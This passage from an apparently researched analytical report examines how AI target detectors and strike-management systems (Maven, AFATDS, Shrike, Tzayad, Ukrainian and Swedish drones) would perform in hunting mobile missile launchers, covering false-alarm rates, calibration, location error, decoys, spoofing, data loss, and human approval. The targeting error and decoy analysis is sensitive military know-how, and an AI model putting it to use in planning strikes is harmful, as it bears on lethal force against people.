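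The researchers then ran the detector over 88,640 square kilometres, cut into 19.7 million overlapping patches. Even with a threshold of 0.99, it flagged about 9,300 patches, or fewer than one in 2,000. The researchers grouped neighbouring detections and discarded isolated ones, which left 2,079 candidate locations. These included 15 of the 16 real sites in the area, for a precision of 0.7%.

IEEE Spectrum wrote that humans had verified the result as "98 percent accurate". That figure comes from the test collection, where one image in five showed a missile site. It doesn't apply to the search, where more than 99% of the candidates were false.

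Six people checked the candidates on the list in an average of about 43 minutes. The two with long experience of satellite images found all 15 sites on the list and accepted no false ones. Four novices, three of them undergraduates, found between 11 and 15 and accepted at most one false site each. Three other people, who had searched the whole area without the software, took about 60 hours on average and did about as well as the novices. A detector with very low precision can save a great deal of work if people can reject its mistakes quickly.

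The sixteenth site shows that the steps after detection can discard a correct result. The network gave one patch there a score of 0.99999, but no neighbouring patch passed the threshold. The grouping step therefore removed the detection as a stray, and none of the reviewers saw it.

Cannaday and colleagues later searched the same area with a newer network. It produced 354 candidates, including all 16 real sites, for a precision of 4.5%. Their second step, which looked for launchers and pads at each candidate, removed more than 85% of the errors. If that reduction applies to all 338 false candidates, about 50 remained alongside the 16 real sites, and precision rose to roughly 25%.

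Missile sites are much easier to detect than a lone launcher. They consist of four to six pads around a centre and can be more than 200 metres across. Marcum and colleagues identified them by this layout because the launchers are often away or under cover. The reviewers could also take their time over each picture, since the sites don't move.

### What a second sensor adds

Checking every detection with a second sensor can reduce false alarms. Suppose a radar image confirms 90% of the real launchers the camera has flagged and 5% of its false alarms. About 4 of the 4.5 launchers and 2.5 of the 50 false alarms remain, so precision rises from 8% to about 62%. Recall falls from 90% to 81%, because the radar misses some of the launchers the camera found.

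This calculation assumes that the two sensors err independently, so that the radar is no more likely to mistake a lorry for a launcher when the camera has already done so. That is often untrue, because both sensors respond to the same object. A long tanker lorry is shaped roughly like a launcher in a photograph, and its metal cylinder may also produce a similar radar echo. Two networks trained on pictures of the same few vehicles may also have the same gaps. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks if the radar still confirms 90% of the real launchers but also confirms more of the camera's mistakes.

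| Camera's false alarms that the radar also passes | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 62% |
| 20% | 10 | 29% |
| 50% | 25 | 14% |
| 90% | 45 | 8% |

In the last row, the radar passes false alarms as often as real launchers, so it adds no information and precision is the same as without the radar.

The makers of a good decoy copy the features that sensors record, so that both the camera and the radar mistake it for a launcher. Suppose that ten of the 10,000 vehicles are decoys, and that each sensor passes a decoy as often as it passes a real launcher. After both checks, about 4 launchers, 8 decoys and 2.5 ordinary vehicles remain, which lowers precision from 62% to 28%.

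More sensors of the same kind would eliminate the remaining false detections of lorries but not those of decoys. With five launchers and ten decoys on the ground, those sensors could not raise precision above one in three. Raising it further would require evidence that sets launchers apart from decoys, such as a recording of how the vehicle arrived or what its crew did. A launch would identify the real launcher, but too late. Iraq's decoys fooled pilots in 1991, and Iran has used decoys too.

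Shared errors also lower recall. A bridge hides a truck from both the camera and the radar, so combining them doesn't help find it.

### Why scores fall in the field

When researchers train and test a detector on parts of one dataset, both parts share places, seasons, cameras and often individual vehicles. In a real search, several of these differ from the training data at once.

Viewing angle is one example. In the standard test on MSTAR, an old American collection of radar images, researchers train on images taken 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15 degrees. A drone may look down much more steeply. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe harder tests at 30 and 45 degrees, but these usually cover only three of the ten vehicle types. Other tests add noise, blur the image, or cover between 10% and 50% of the vehicle. Researchers have used more than 33 kinds of these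 harder tests, so it is difficult to say which method works best under such conditions.

Weather and battle damage also change the target's appearance. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, reports that the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The algorithms may have relied on the turret to recognise a tank. The review adds that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2021 and 2022, Maven's staff reduced more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

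Dust and haze reduce contrast and hide fine detail, but they don't always prevent detection. Pritt shows a hazy satellite image in which his software found all nine airliners. This was one image, though, and airliners have large, distinctive outlines. If a launcher fills a few hundred pixels, dust could hide the only features that distinguish it from a lorry.

Even in clear weather, a detector can mistake civilian vehicles for launchers of a similar shape. Pritt trained a detector to find excavators, and on satellite images 19% of its detections were wrong. Many of these were ground graders, another kind of construction machine. He then retrained the network with ground graders as a separate class, using only 83 examples. Precision rose from 81% to 91%, and recall from 89% to 95%.

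This remedy should help with launchers if developers know in advance which lorries cause confusion and can collect pictures of them, but it can't help if a launcher and a lorry look the same from above, as a closed container launcher and a container lorry may. Even some ordinary trucks are hard to identify. A network that Pritt trained on 60 classes of object labelled only 28% of utility trucks correctly.

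A detector's scores don't always fall in a new region. Chern and colleagues trained a detector on gas wells in Pennsylvania, New Mexico, Canada and Russia, then tested it on 44 wells in North Dakota, a region it had never processed. Recall was 90% and precision 85%, almost the same as in the four training regions. The variety of the training images probably helped, since they included desert, snow and several designs of well. Marcum and colleagues found a benefit from specialising. Their network trained only on Chinese sites scored 98.2%, while one trained on sites around the world scored 96.8%. They tested the Chinese network on Chinese sites, so the result doesn't show how well a specialised network would do abroad.

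Developers seldom have many pictures of the enemy's own vehicles in the enemy's own country, so a launcher hunt would seldom resemble the Chinese case. An enemy can also repaint a truck or change its cover, which is far easier than moving a gas well.

Even a stable precision figure may not apply where targets are rarer. In North Dakota, a recall of 90% and a precision of 85% mean about 40 correct detections and 7 false ones in 120 square kilometres. At the same rate, the software would raise about 580 false alarms over 10,000 square kilometres. If that larger area contained only five wells, precision would be below 1%, even with the same recall.

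Camouflage is meant to prevent detection. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapon maker, Matviyuk, who considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". This limit is notable because he has a commercial interest in the technology. His assessment does not cover mobile launchers, whose crews survive by hiding.

### When a score of 0.9 doesn't mean 90%

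A detector's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its labels are right. To check this, researchers group detections by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of detections that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

A detector can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it scores its labels at 0.3 and is right 30% of the time, it is well calibrated, and an officer can tell from the score that most of these detections are wrong.

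The US Air Force tested target recognition software with data from two sensors. The first looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, and the second looked for several missiles from almost directly above. With data from the second sensor, the software was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his remarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) picked them up.

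This test is close to the problem of finding ballistic missile launchers, but the account of it is short and comes from one officer. It doesn't give the number of images or define "right". The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test can't show which caused the drop. Even so, the gap of about 65 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is far too large to be due to rounding.

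This overconfidence arises partly because a network's measured error during training keeps shrinking as the network gives correct labels higher scores, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Many classifiers also have to divide their score among the classes they have learned, so one class may receive most of the score even when the vehicle is unlike anything in the training set.

A detector's scores can be too high when launchers are rarer in the field than in the images used to calibrate it, even if the images look the same. Suppose that developers calibrate a detector on a collection in which half the vehicles are launchers. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is a launcher. The odds were even before the detector analyzed the image, so the image multiplied them by nine. In the earlier traffic example, where launchers are outnumbered 2,000 to 1, the same image gives odds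 of only 9 to 2,000. The detector would still give a score of 0.9, but the label would be right less than 0.5% of the time.

In the Missouri search, each of the 2,079 candidates was based on at least two patches with scores above 0.99, but only about one candidate in 140 was real. This did little harm because the researchers used the scores to choose and rank candidates for people to check, which works as long as real sites tend to score higher than false ones. The scores would do harm if someone read 0.99 as a 99% chance of being right, or if other software used them to assign weapons to targets.

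Developers can recalibrate the scores, but the correction holds only for conditions like those in the images they used. For a launcher hunt, they would need recent images of the same country from the same sensors, and reliable knowledge of what each vehicle was. They would also need to know how common launchers are, which a mobile force tries to conceal. Unverified strike reports are a poor substitute for this knowledge, as the aircrews' claims of 1991 showed.

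### What is known about detectors in use

Published accuracy figures for military systems in service are few and vague. Maven's first product searched video from ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, in the Middle East in December 2017. A week after combat trials began, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which took the figure from Defense One. The article doesn't define accuracy. The categories were much broader than "missile launcher", and the software is nearly nine years old, so the figure is weak evidence of Maven's accuracy today.

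CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, written during the 2026 war, describes how the current system marks possible targets with yellow boxes that analysts then review. It gives no recall, precision or false-alarm rate. It reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had used more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This is good evidence that the system saves labour, but it doesn't show how many of the software's labels were correct.

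Those exercises also served as operational tests. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* says they began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The organisers know where every target is on a range, so they could count misses and false alarms exactly. But a range has far fewer civilian lorries than an Iranian highway, and the people who place the targets aren't trying to protect them.

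The 2026 test by Liezenga and colleagues gives firmer numbers, but only for freely available detectors. Strike totals don't show how accurate a detector is. The Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war. The White House said that all were legitimate, while The New York Times and other media reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. Even if all 13,000 had been correct targets, the count would leave out everything that the software flagged and people rejected, so it could not be used to calculate the detector's precision. It also leaves out the launchers that the software missed.

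None of these published tests measures precision on missile launchers in a live campaign. To measure it, an air force would have to take a random sample of the vehicles its software flagged as launchers, including those it never struck, and find out by other means what each one was. Its own analysts' decisions would help only if they were usually right.

Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the launchers that went unnoticed. Each launch proves where and when a launcher was present, so staff could check any drone footage of that spot to see whether the software had flagged the vehicle. This check would not cover launchers that stayed hidden and never fired.

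## How a detection becomes a target in strike-management software

A detector outputs a box in an image, with a label and a score. A strike-management system needs a position on the Earth, a time, and enough other information for someone to judge whether to act. Software on the drone or at its ground station works out this information and sends it to the system as a message.

### From a box to a position

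The software calculates a line from the camera through the truck, using the drone's position (usually from satellite navigation), the direction the aircraft is pointing, the angle of the camera turret and the position of the box within the frame. It then finds where that line meets the ground, using terrain heights from a stored map. Some turrets also carry a laser that measures the distance to the truck, which makes the map much less important.

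Suppose a drone flies 5,000 metres above the ground and films a launcher 10 kilometres away, looking 30 degrees below the horizon. If the software has the camera's angle slightly wrong, the calculated position moves sideways:

sideways error = distance × angular error (in radians)

An error of one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, therefore moves the position by 10 metres. The same error up or down moves it by 10 / sin 30°, or 20 metres, towards or away from the drone, because the line of sight meets the ground at a slant. A terrain map that is wrong by 10 metres adds another 10 / tan 30°, or about 17 metres, in that direction.

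If the drone's own position is also off by 5 metres and all these errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives a target location error of about 27 metres along the line of sight and 11 metres across it. If a drone at the same distance looked down by only 10 degrees, the error along the line of sight would be about 80 metres.

Clock errors also affect the target's calculated position. If a drone is flying at 50 metres a second and its recorded position is a fifth of a second older than the picture, the target's calculated position will be off by 10 metres.

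### Why a live track is better than a coordinate

A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres a second. After 60 seconds it is about 670 metres from where the drone saw it, 25 times the 27-metre error. The entire delay would have to be under two and a half seconds for the truck to have moved less than 27 metres. A better camera or terrain map barely improves the accuracy of a moving launcher's reported position if the message waits a minute for someone to open it.

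With a live track, the drone keeps its camera on the truck and sends a new position every second or so. The latest position is off by only about 11 metres, plus the distance the truck covers while the message travels. Software can also use the truck's speed and direction from the track to estimate where the truck will be when a weapon arrives. If the speed is off by 10%, a one-minute prediction along a straight road is off by about 67 metres. At a junction the prediction may be useless, and the camera has to show which way the truck went.

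If an officer judges from the picture that a truck is a launcher and sends only its position, a different truck may be there a minute later. A continuous track ties the officer's judgement to the vehicle itself. The track breaks when the truck passes under a bridge, and somebody then has to identify the truck again.

A single coordinate can be enough for a weapon that flies to a fixed point to hit a launcher that has parked to fire, because the launcher stays in place until the crew drives off. Hitting a moving launcher requires a weapon that can follow a laser spot or receive new positions in flight.

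### What the message carries

A useful target message has at least six kinds of information. The values here continue the example.

| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Latitude, longitude, height | Nobody can aim at the target |
| Location error | 27 m | Staff can't tell whether the position is good enough for a given weapon |
| Time of observation | 12:04:10 | Software can't estimate how far the truck has driven since |
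| Label | Missile launcher | Staff can't tell what the drone found |
| Confidence | 0.62 | A doubtful detection looks like a firm one |
| Source | Drone 3, infrared camera | One detection can pass for two |

Drones, headquarters and weapons come from different makers and decades, so they need common data formats. MITRE, an American research organisation, developed one widely used format, Cursor on Target, for the US Air Force in the early 2000s. Its core fields include the position, the horizontal and vertical error, and the time after which the report is out of date. It has no core field for a detector's confidence score. Developers can include one in an optional part of the message, but a receiving system that doesn't recognise it will probably ignore it.

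Where two systems use different formats, a gateway translates between them. Translating even the drone's own data takes a lot of work. Shrike, an American system that finds artillery targets in drone video, works only with drones that transmit the measurements it needs to calculate positions. Mueller (2025) reports in *AI, drones help Soldiers speed up artillery missions* that a standard for these measurements exists but manufacturers apply it differently. Shrike's developers therefore check each drone's feed and write a "shim", a small translating program, for any feed that departs from the standard.

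A gateway can lose information without producing an error message. If the receiving format has no field for the location error, the gateway may pass on only the position, written to the nearest metre, which looks very exact to the officer who receives it. A gateway can also pass on the error figure but change its meaning. Some systems give the radius of a circle that should contain the target half the time, while others use a circle that should contain it 90% of the time. When errors are equal in all directions and follow a bell curve, the second radius is about 1.8 times the first. A gateway that copies "27 metres" from a 50% field into a 90% field therefore makes the position look almost twice as accurate as it is.

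Confidence scores get lost in much the same way. A score of 0.62 may pass the threshold for showing a truck to an analyst, and the next system may then store only the word "launcher". As the previous section explained, the score may not be the probability that the label is right, but without it nobody later in the process can have the doubtful cases checked first.

### What the receiving system does

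The software must first work out whether a report describes a new target. Suppose two drones report launchers 130 metres apart, with ten seconds between the reports. One truck could have driven 110 metres in that time, and location errors could account for the rest, so the reports may well describe the same launcher. If both drones made their observations at the same moment, there are probably two launchers, because two 27-metre errors would be unlikely to explain the gap. Without the times and errors, the software cannot reliably distinguish these cases. A launcher is missed if reports of two launchers are merged, and if one launcher is recorded as two, a second weapon can be sent at a truck that the first has already destroyed.

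The steps that follow detection are decades older than today's image recognition. *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes how the US Army's fire-support software handles a surface-to-surface missile as a target. The first version of the software had just finished its initial operational test. The software receives the target digitally from an intelligence system, or directly from a radar aircraft. It automatically looks the target up on the commander's list of priority targets and pairs it with a weapon. It also checks for restrictions that staff have entered, such as areas closed to fire.

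In Hughes's example, the path of the Army's own missile crosses a corridor for friendly aircraft, so an amber warning appears on the operator's screen. The operator clicks "OK", and the software sends a request to an Army liaison team that works with the air operations centre. Someone there approves or refuses it, and an approved mission goes digitally to the firing unit.

Hughes adds that in the "optimum system" this could run with no operator intervention at the corps headquarters cell. Software would apply lists and restrictions that people had entered beforehand, and nobody in that cell would look at the individual target. This would remove a person who could have stopped the mission, as well as the people who relay data. The automation applies only to that cell, and Hughes is describing how designers planned the system to work, not reporting that any unit fought this way.

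These checks depend on what people have entered. In a fraction of a second, software can compare a position with a no-strike list, which marks places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals and schools. But it can't protect a hospital missing from the list, or a friendly patrol that hasn't reported its position for ten minutes. The comparison should also account for the location error. A launcher reported 40 metres from a clinic could be considerably closer if the error is 27 metres, and a check that treats the position as exact would miss this.

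AFATDS is still in service, and newer software feeds it data. *138th Field Artillery Brigade Incorporates Artificial Intelligence* (Lyddane, 2024) describes five soldiers at the American air operations centre in Qatar working with Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. Maven's algorithms search for enemy equipment, and staff check the results. Once they confirm a target, they can pass the information to AFATDS to generate a fire mission, which is a well-documented machine-to-machine transfer. The team sends its data digitally to the brigade's fire-control staff in Jordan.

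The US Army plans to replace most of AFATDS by 2030 with the Artillery Execution Suite, which runs on laptops, tablets and phones, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The Army reports that soldiers have completed a series of practice fire missions on the suite without help from the developers.

### Maven Smart System

Maven puts most of these steps on one screen. According to CSIS's description of the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a target the software has detected and sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. An algorithm proposes and ranks these options, and the user compares their time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through drone or satellite feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, in which "humans were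 literally moving detections left and right".

A demonstration shows what a user can click, but not whether that user has the authority to approve a strike. In the version that CSET studied in exercises, the software sends a strike request to the chain of command for approval. The two accounts are consistent if the person who orders the strike on screen already has that approval or the authority to give it.

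Approval time also affects the choice of weapon. Suppose a launcher will stay on its pad for another eight minutes. An armed drone can hit it three minutes after the order, a ground-launched rocket after six and a jet after eleven. If approval takes four minutes, only the drone will arrive in time. If it takes one minute, the rocket will also arrive in time, and staff can choose whichever of the two puts nearby people at less risk. The ranking is therefore only useful if the software has a realistic estimate of approval time.

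After the strike, Maven can store the battle damage assessment alongside the target, according to CSET. If someone mistakenly records a burning tanker lorry as a destroyed launcher, the real launcher may drop off the target list while it can still fire.

Large language models were added more recently, alongside image-recognition software. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said they can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. They can also answer analysts' questions in ordinary language and suggest courses of action. According to an unnamed official at the US agency for satellite imagery, they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The official doesn't give the starting speed or say which steps are included, so these figures don't establish that strikes on launchers are fifty times faster.

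### Claimed speed and measured speed

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. That count doesn't measure the time from a detection to a strike, and staff had presumably prepared many of the fixed sites on the list before the war. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* credits Maven with cutting strike planning from hours or days to minutes. Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare* relays a similar account from the Financial Times, in which planners used to print documents and wait for senior commanders to approve them. Neither article gives separate times for planning, approval and the weapon's flight.

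Army leaders also talk of making 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. CSET presents this as a hope, and nobody has reported a unit reaching that rate.

Shrike covers a smaller part of the chain but explains unusually clearly what the software replaces. An artillery observer normally uses a range finder, satellite navigation, compass, map and protractor to work out their own position and the target's, then radios the details to the people who aim the guns. Mueller describes a demonstration in Pennsylvania in July 2025 in which software found targets in video from a small commercial drone, located them, and calculated how to fire at them. A soldier accepts or rejects each proposal.

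The account comes from the National Guard, whose soldiers took part. The Guard says that calling for fire now takes "seconds instead of minutes" but gives no timings, number of trials or location errors. The claim is plausible, because computers measure angles and relay numbers much faster than people do. However, practice targets within artillery range are much easier to target than a launcher hundreds of kilometres inside Iran.

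Israel's Tzayad, short for "digital ground army", is a command system for ground forces. The military introduced it more than 20 years ago and is now adding AI to the latest version. Commanders see Israeli forces and known enemy positions on a computer, tablet or phone. A commander who finds a target can pass it straight to the air force or navy, according to Ynet.

Yehuda of Elbit Systems gave Ynet a figure of under a minute for Tzayad working with drones such as the Hermes 900. It isn't clear whether the minute ends when the operator gets the alert, when the operator decides, or when a weapon hits. For a launcher on its pad, those events could be several minutes apart. Yehuda also doesn't report that Tzayad carried the positions of Iranian launchers, as opposed to targets nearer Israel's borders.

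Ukraine has focused more on connecting many cheap sources. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that the country's military increasingly requires drones and other reconnaissance systems to send data to shared platforms. The best known is Delta, the defence ministry's battlefield map, which receives data from American Skydio drones, a network of microphones and a program that analyses intercepted Russian messages. Onboard recognition software works at an average range of one kilometre in combat and up to two in good conditions, far less than a large surveillance drone needs.

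In August 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry said that AI saves analysts up to 90% of the time they spend searching photographs and video for the enemy. RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу* (2026) reports this figure and the ministry's statement that a person makes the final decision to strike. The saving applies only to the search stage. If searching takes 10 minutes of a 30-minute process, a 90% cut saves 9 minutes, or 30% of the total. The ministry does not explain how it made the estimate, and 90% is the best case.

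The table marks which steps software performs in the published accounts. A dash means that they don't describe the step.

| Step | AFATDS (1995) | Maven | Shrike | Tzayad | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the object | – | Software, then analyst | Software | Software | Software, then analyst |
| Calculate its position | – | – | Software | – | – |
| Check restrictions and friendly forces | Software warns | Shown to the user | – | Friendly forces shown | – |
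| Propose a weapon or firing solution | Software | Software ranks, user picks | Software | – | – |
| Approve the strike | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Send the target onwards | Software | Software | Software | Software, once a commander acts | Software |

In all five columns, software sends the data and a person approves the strike. The one partial exception is the AFATDS plan for a cell without operator intervention, which was still a plan in Hughes's account. None of the accounts includes an independently measured time between first detecting a missile launcher and striking it.

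### Jamming and false positions

An enemy who jams the drone's radio link stops the video, the target messages or both. The receiving system still shows the last position it received. If the display doesn't distinguish this old position from a current one, an officer may think the truck is parked when the system has actually lost track of it. An expiry time on each report helps if the receiving software acts on it. Software on the drone can keep following the truck while the link is down, but nobody on the ground can use that track until the link returns.

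When satellite navigation is jammed, the drone has to estimate its position with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and small errors build up. A good aircraft unit drifts by about a nautical mile an hour, so after ten minutes the position could be about 300 metres off. If the software tracks this drift, it can increase the error margin reported in each message so that staff know to be careful.

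False satellite signals, known as spoofing, are harder to notice. If they make the navigation unit place the drone 500 metres east of its true position, every launcher it reports also appears 500 metres too far east. The messages still give an error of 27 metres, because the software calculates that figure as if navigation were working. Averaging a hundred detections doesn't help, since all of them are wrong in the same direction. A bomb that flies to the coordinates would land half a kilometre from the launcher, possibly on a building that nobody had checked. A laser-guided weapon could still hit the launcher if the drone kept its laser on it, because the weapon follows the reflected light.

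Staff can catch an error like this by comparing the drone's video with a satellite image of the place it reports. If the video shows a bridge and the satellite image doesn't, something is wrong. In open desert, there may be no bridge or building to compare.

### One error in many systems

A fast network can also make a weak report look stronger by copying it. In the earlier example of five launchers among 10,000 vehicles, a detector's alert multiplied the odds that a truck was a launcher by 180, from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 to 11, or an 8% chance. Suppose the alert reaches headquarters twice, once from the drone's ground station and once through an allied network that has copied it. If software counts these as two independent detections, it multiplies the odds by 180 again, to about 16 to 1, or a 94% chance. The true chance is still 8%, because there was only one observation.

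The source field and a unique identifier prevent this if every system preserves them. They are also needed to correct mistakes. When an analyst realises that a reported launcher is a tanker lorry, the correction has to reach every system that holds a copy of the report. Any system that gave the report a new identifier may keep the lorry on its target list.

In the best-documented recent failure of target data, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Intercept (2026) reported that preliminary military findings attributed the strike to a targeting error. An official it quoted said Central Command, which ran the American campaign, had used long-outdated coordinates from another defence agency. Just Security, an American legal publication,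 names the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose data still classed the school as part of a naval base next door. It says Central Command's officers created the coordinates themselves from that data, reportedly without checking newer images. In both accounts, a wrong entry in the agency's records was carried into a strike plan.

*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article in The Decoder that draws on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated successor is years late.

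Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that seems to conflict with this. Three sources told CNN that the targeting systems did warn that some Iranian records were old and needed review, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. The two accounts can both be true, because the targeting systems could have shown a warning about a record's age while the note about what had changed was in another system. Even the general warning was a reason to check a new satellite image.

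The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Maven drew on the outdated data and that some of Central Command's staff apparently expected it to catch old or contradictory intelligence. In the same article, Palantir, which makes the platform, says it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and that Palantir later built tools to recheck the intelligence behind a target. Software can pass on a false record while working as designed, and a cleaner display may make the record look more trustworthy than it did in the old database.

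A launcher's position goes out of date in minutes, whereas the school's record could become outdated over years, so the two errors need different checks. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. That might well have caught the error about the school, which had its own entrances and a painted sports field. It would do little for a truck that appears on no map. The only adequate check in that case is to look at the vehicle again shortly before the weapon arrives.

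## What people still decide, and how well they can check

A second look at the vehicle protects people only if the person looking can recognise a mistake and has the power to stop the strike. People can take part in a launcher hunt in at least five ways, so knowing that "a human is involved" is of little use without knowing that person's role.

| Role | What the person needs | When the work happens |
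|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to search | Reports of tunnels, pads and earlier launches; knowledge of civilian traffic | Hours or days before a launcher appears |
| Confirming the label | Video of the vehicle, a second sensor, pictures of similar lorries | Seconds for a raised missile, minutes for a closed container lorry |
| Approving the strike | The confirmed label, the location error, what stands nearby, the weapon's effects | Minutes, while the launcher is on its pad |
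| Stopping the strike | Live video and a working link to the weapon | The last minutes or seconds before impact |
| Only setting rules beforehand | Tests of how the software errs in that kind of place | Days or weeks before; nobody looks at the individual vehicle |

The times are rough estimates for a launcher that stands on its pad for about ten minutes.

A person in one role can't make up for the lack of a person in another. An officer who chose the search area yesterday doesn't know that a tanker lorry has parked there today. An officer who approves a strike from a label and a position can compare the position with a no-strike list, but can't tell whether the vehicle is a launcher. If the analyst who confirms the label sees only the frame that the software selected, a good decoy will probably fool the analyst too.

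Engineers often describe the human role as either "man in the loop" or "man on the loop". Irina Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian weapon maker Fire Point, told UNN that her company uses both. In the first, a person takes part in the critical decision. In the second, the system carries out some steps alone while an operator watches and can intervene. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are busy with another screen. A strike that needs their approval then doesn't happen, but one they can only veto goes ahead.

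### Whether a person stands in the Israeli chain

Two statements from people close to Israel's systems indicate that a person still decides whether to strike. Yehuda, the Elbit executive who gave Ynet the figure of under a minute, said the operator is told, "Here's the truck. Decide whether to strike it." CTech's *From drones to warnings* reports that a senior Israeli military official told reporters during the 2026 war that the military doesn't allow AI systems to make autonomous decisions, particularly in life-and-death situations.

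If both men are right, "without human intermediaries" can describe how the data travels but not how Israel decides on a strike. But neither statement shows how carefully anyone checks the target. If Yehuda's minute includes the decision, and detection and transfer take 20 seconds, the operator has 40 seconds left. Yehuda didn't describe what the operator sees besides the truck.

The official described a policy but did not say how long reviews take or how often people refuse a proposed target. CTech lists systems that detect hostile drones, plan missions and warn civilians of missiles, but no drones that hunt launchers. Ynet also reports that swarms of drones can in some cases go out autonomously "to locate and neutralize threats", which is hard to reconcile with the policy. It gives no example and may be describing a product on offer rather than one in service.

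A refusal rate would be useful but hard to interpret. If operators approve 99 of every 100 proposals, the software may be excellent or the operators may not be checking. An air force could tell the two apart by adding known false targets to the queue and counting how many its operators accept. Airports test X-ray screeners in much the same way, with images of fake weapons.

### Drones that select a vehicle themselves

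In the Swedish demonstration that Amir reported in September 2026, software selected a target without a person confirming it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a person pressed a button to start the mission. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took under 320 seconds and didn't need a radio link.

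People had set the drone's limits. Amir's headline mentions a map drawn by a human, and Tom's Hardware refers to parameters for engaging an armoured engineering vehicle. Within those limits nobody had to confirm the choice of target, though a pilot stood by as a failsafe. The pilot would have had about two minutes, from the end of the search to the end of the mission, to notice a mistake, and would have needed a working link to stop the drone remotely. The software is marketed mainly on its ability to keep working when jamming cuts that link, and in that case the pilot could not intervene.

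Scaleout Systems, the Swedish company that developed the software, has also tested it on launchers. Its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) lists a "TEL vehicle", a command vehicle and a radar vehicle among the target types in an arctic test. Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate demonstration. According to the company, no operator was in the loop while the drone pursued its target. The company doesn't report whether the launcher was real, how often the software chose the wrong target, or how many ordinary lorries were in the area.

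A NATO innovation programme gave Scaleout's project 100,000 euros. Tom's Hardware reports no NATO order for the weapon and no use of it in combat.

Operators have a somewhat larger role with the Ukrainian drones that search alone after losing their link, because they first guide the drones to the area. One expert told UNN that software can't yet choose which vehicle to hunt and only steers toward the object most like a stored image. The Swedish software did rank several candidates, but people could configure the criteria, so the two accounts differ less than they seem.

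An operator's choice of search area protects people outside it only if the drone calculates its own position correctly. If false satellite signals shift that calculated position by 500 metres, the area the drone searches shifts too. UNN's expert warns that a system error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

Civilians inside the area have even less protection. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which relays The New York Times. Operators directed the drone part of the way, and its software reportedly selected the final target. The account comes from Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists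 who examined the wreckage. A recovered computer is better evidence of what a drone was able to do than of what its operators intended it to hit.

### What experiments on automation bias found

A person who confirms every target may still accept a wrong label because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people and were caused partly by the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles. The crews' established practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

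People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's output when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

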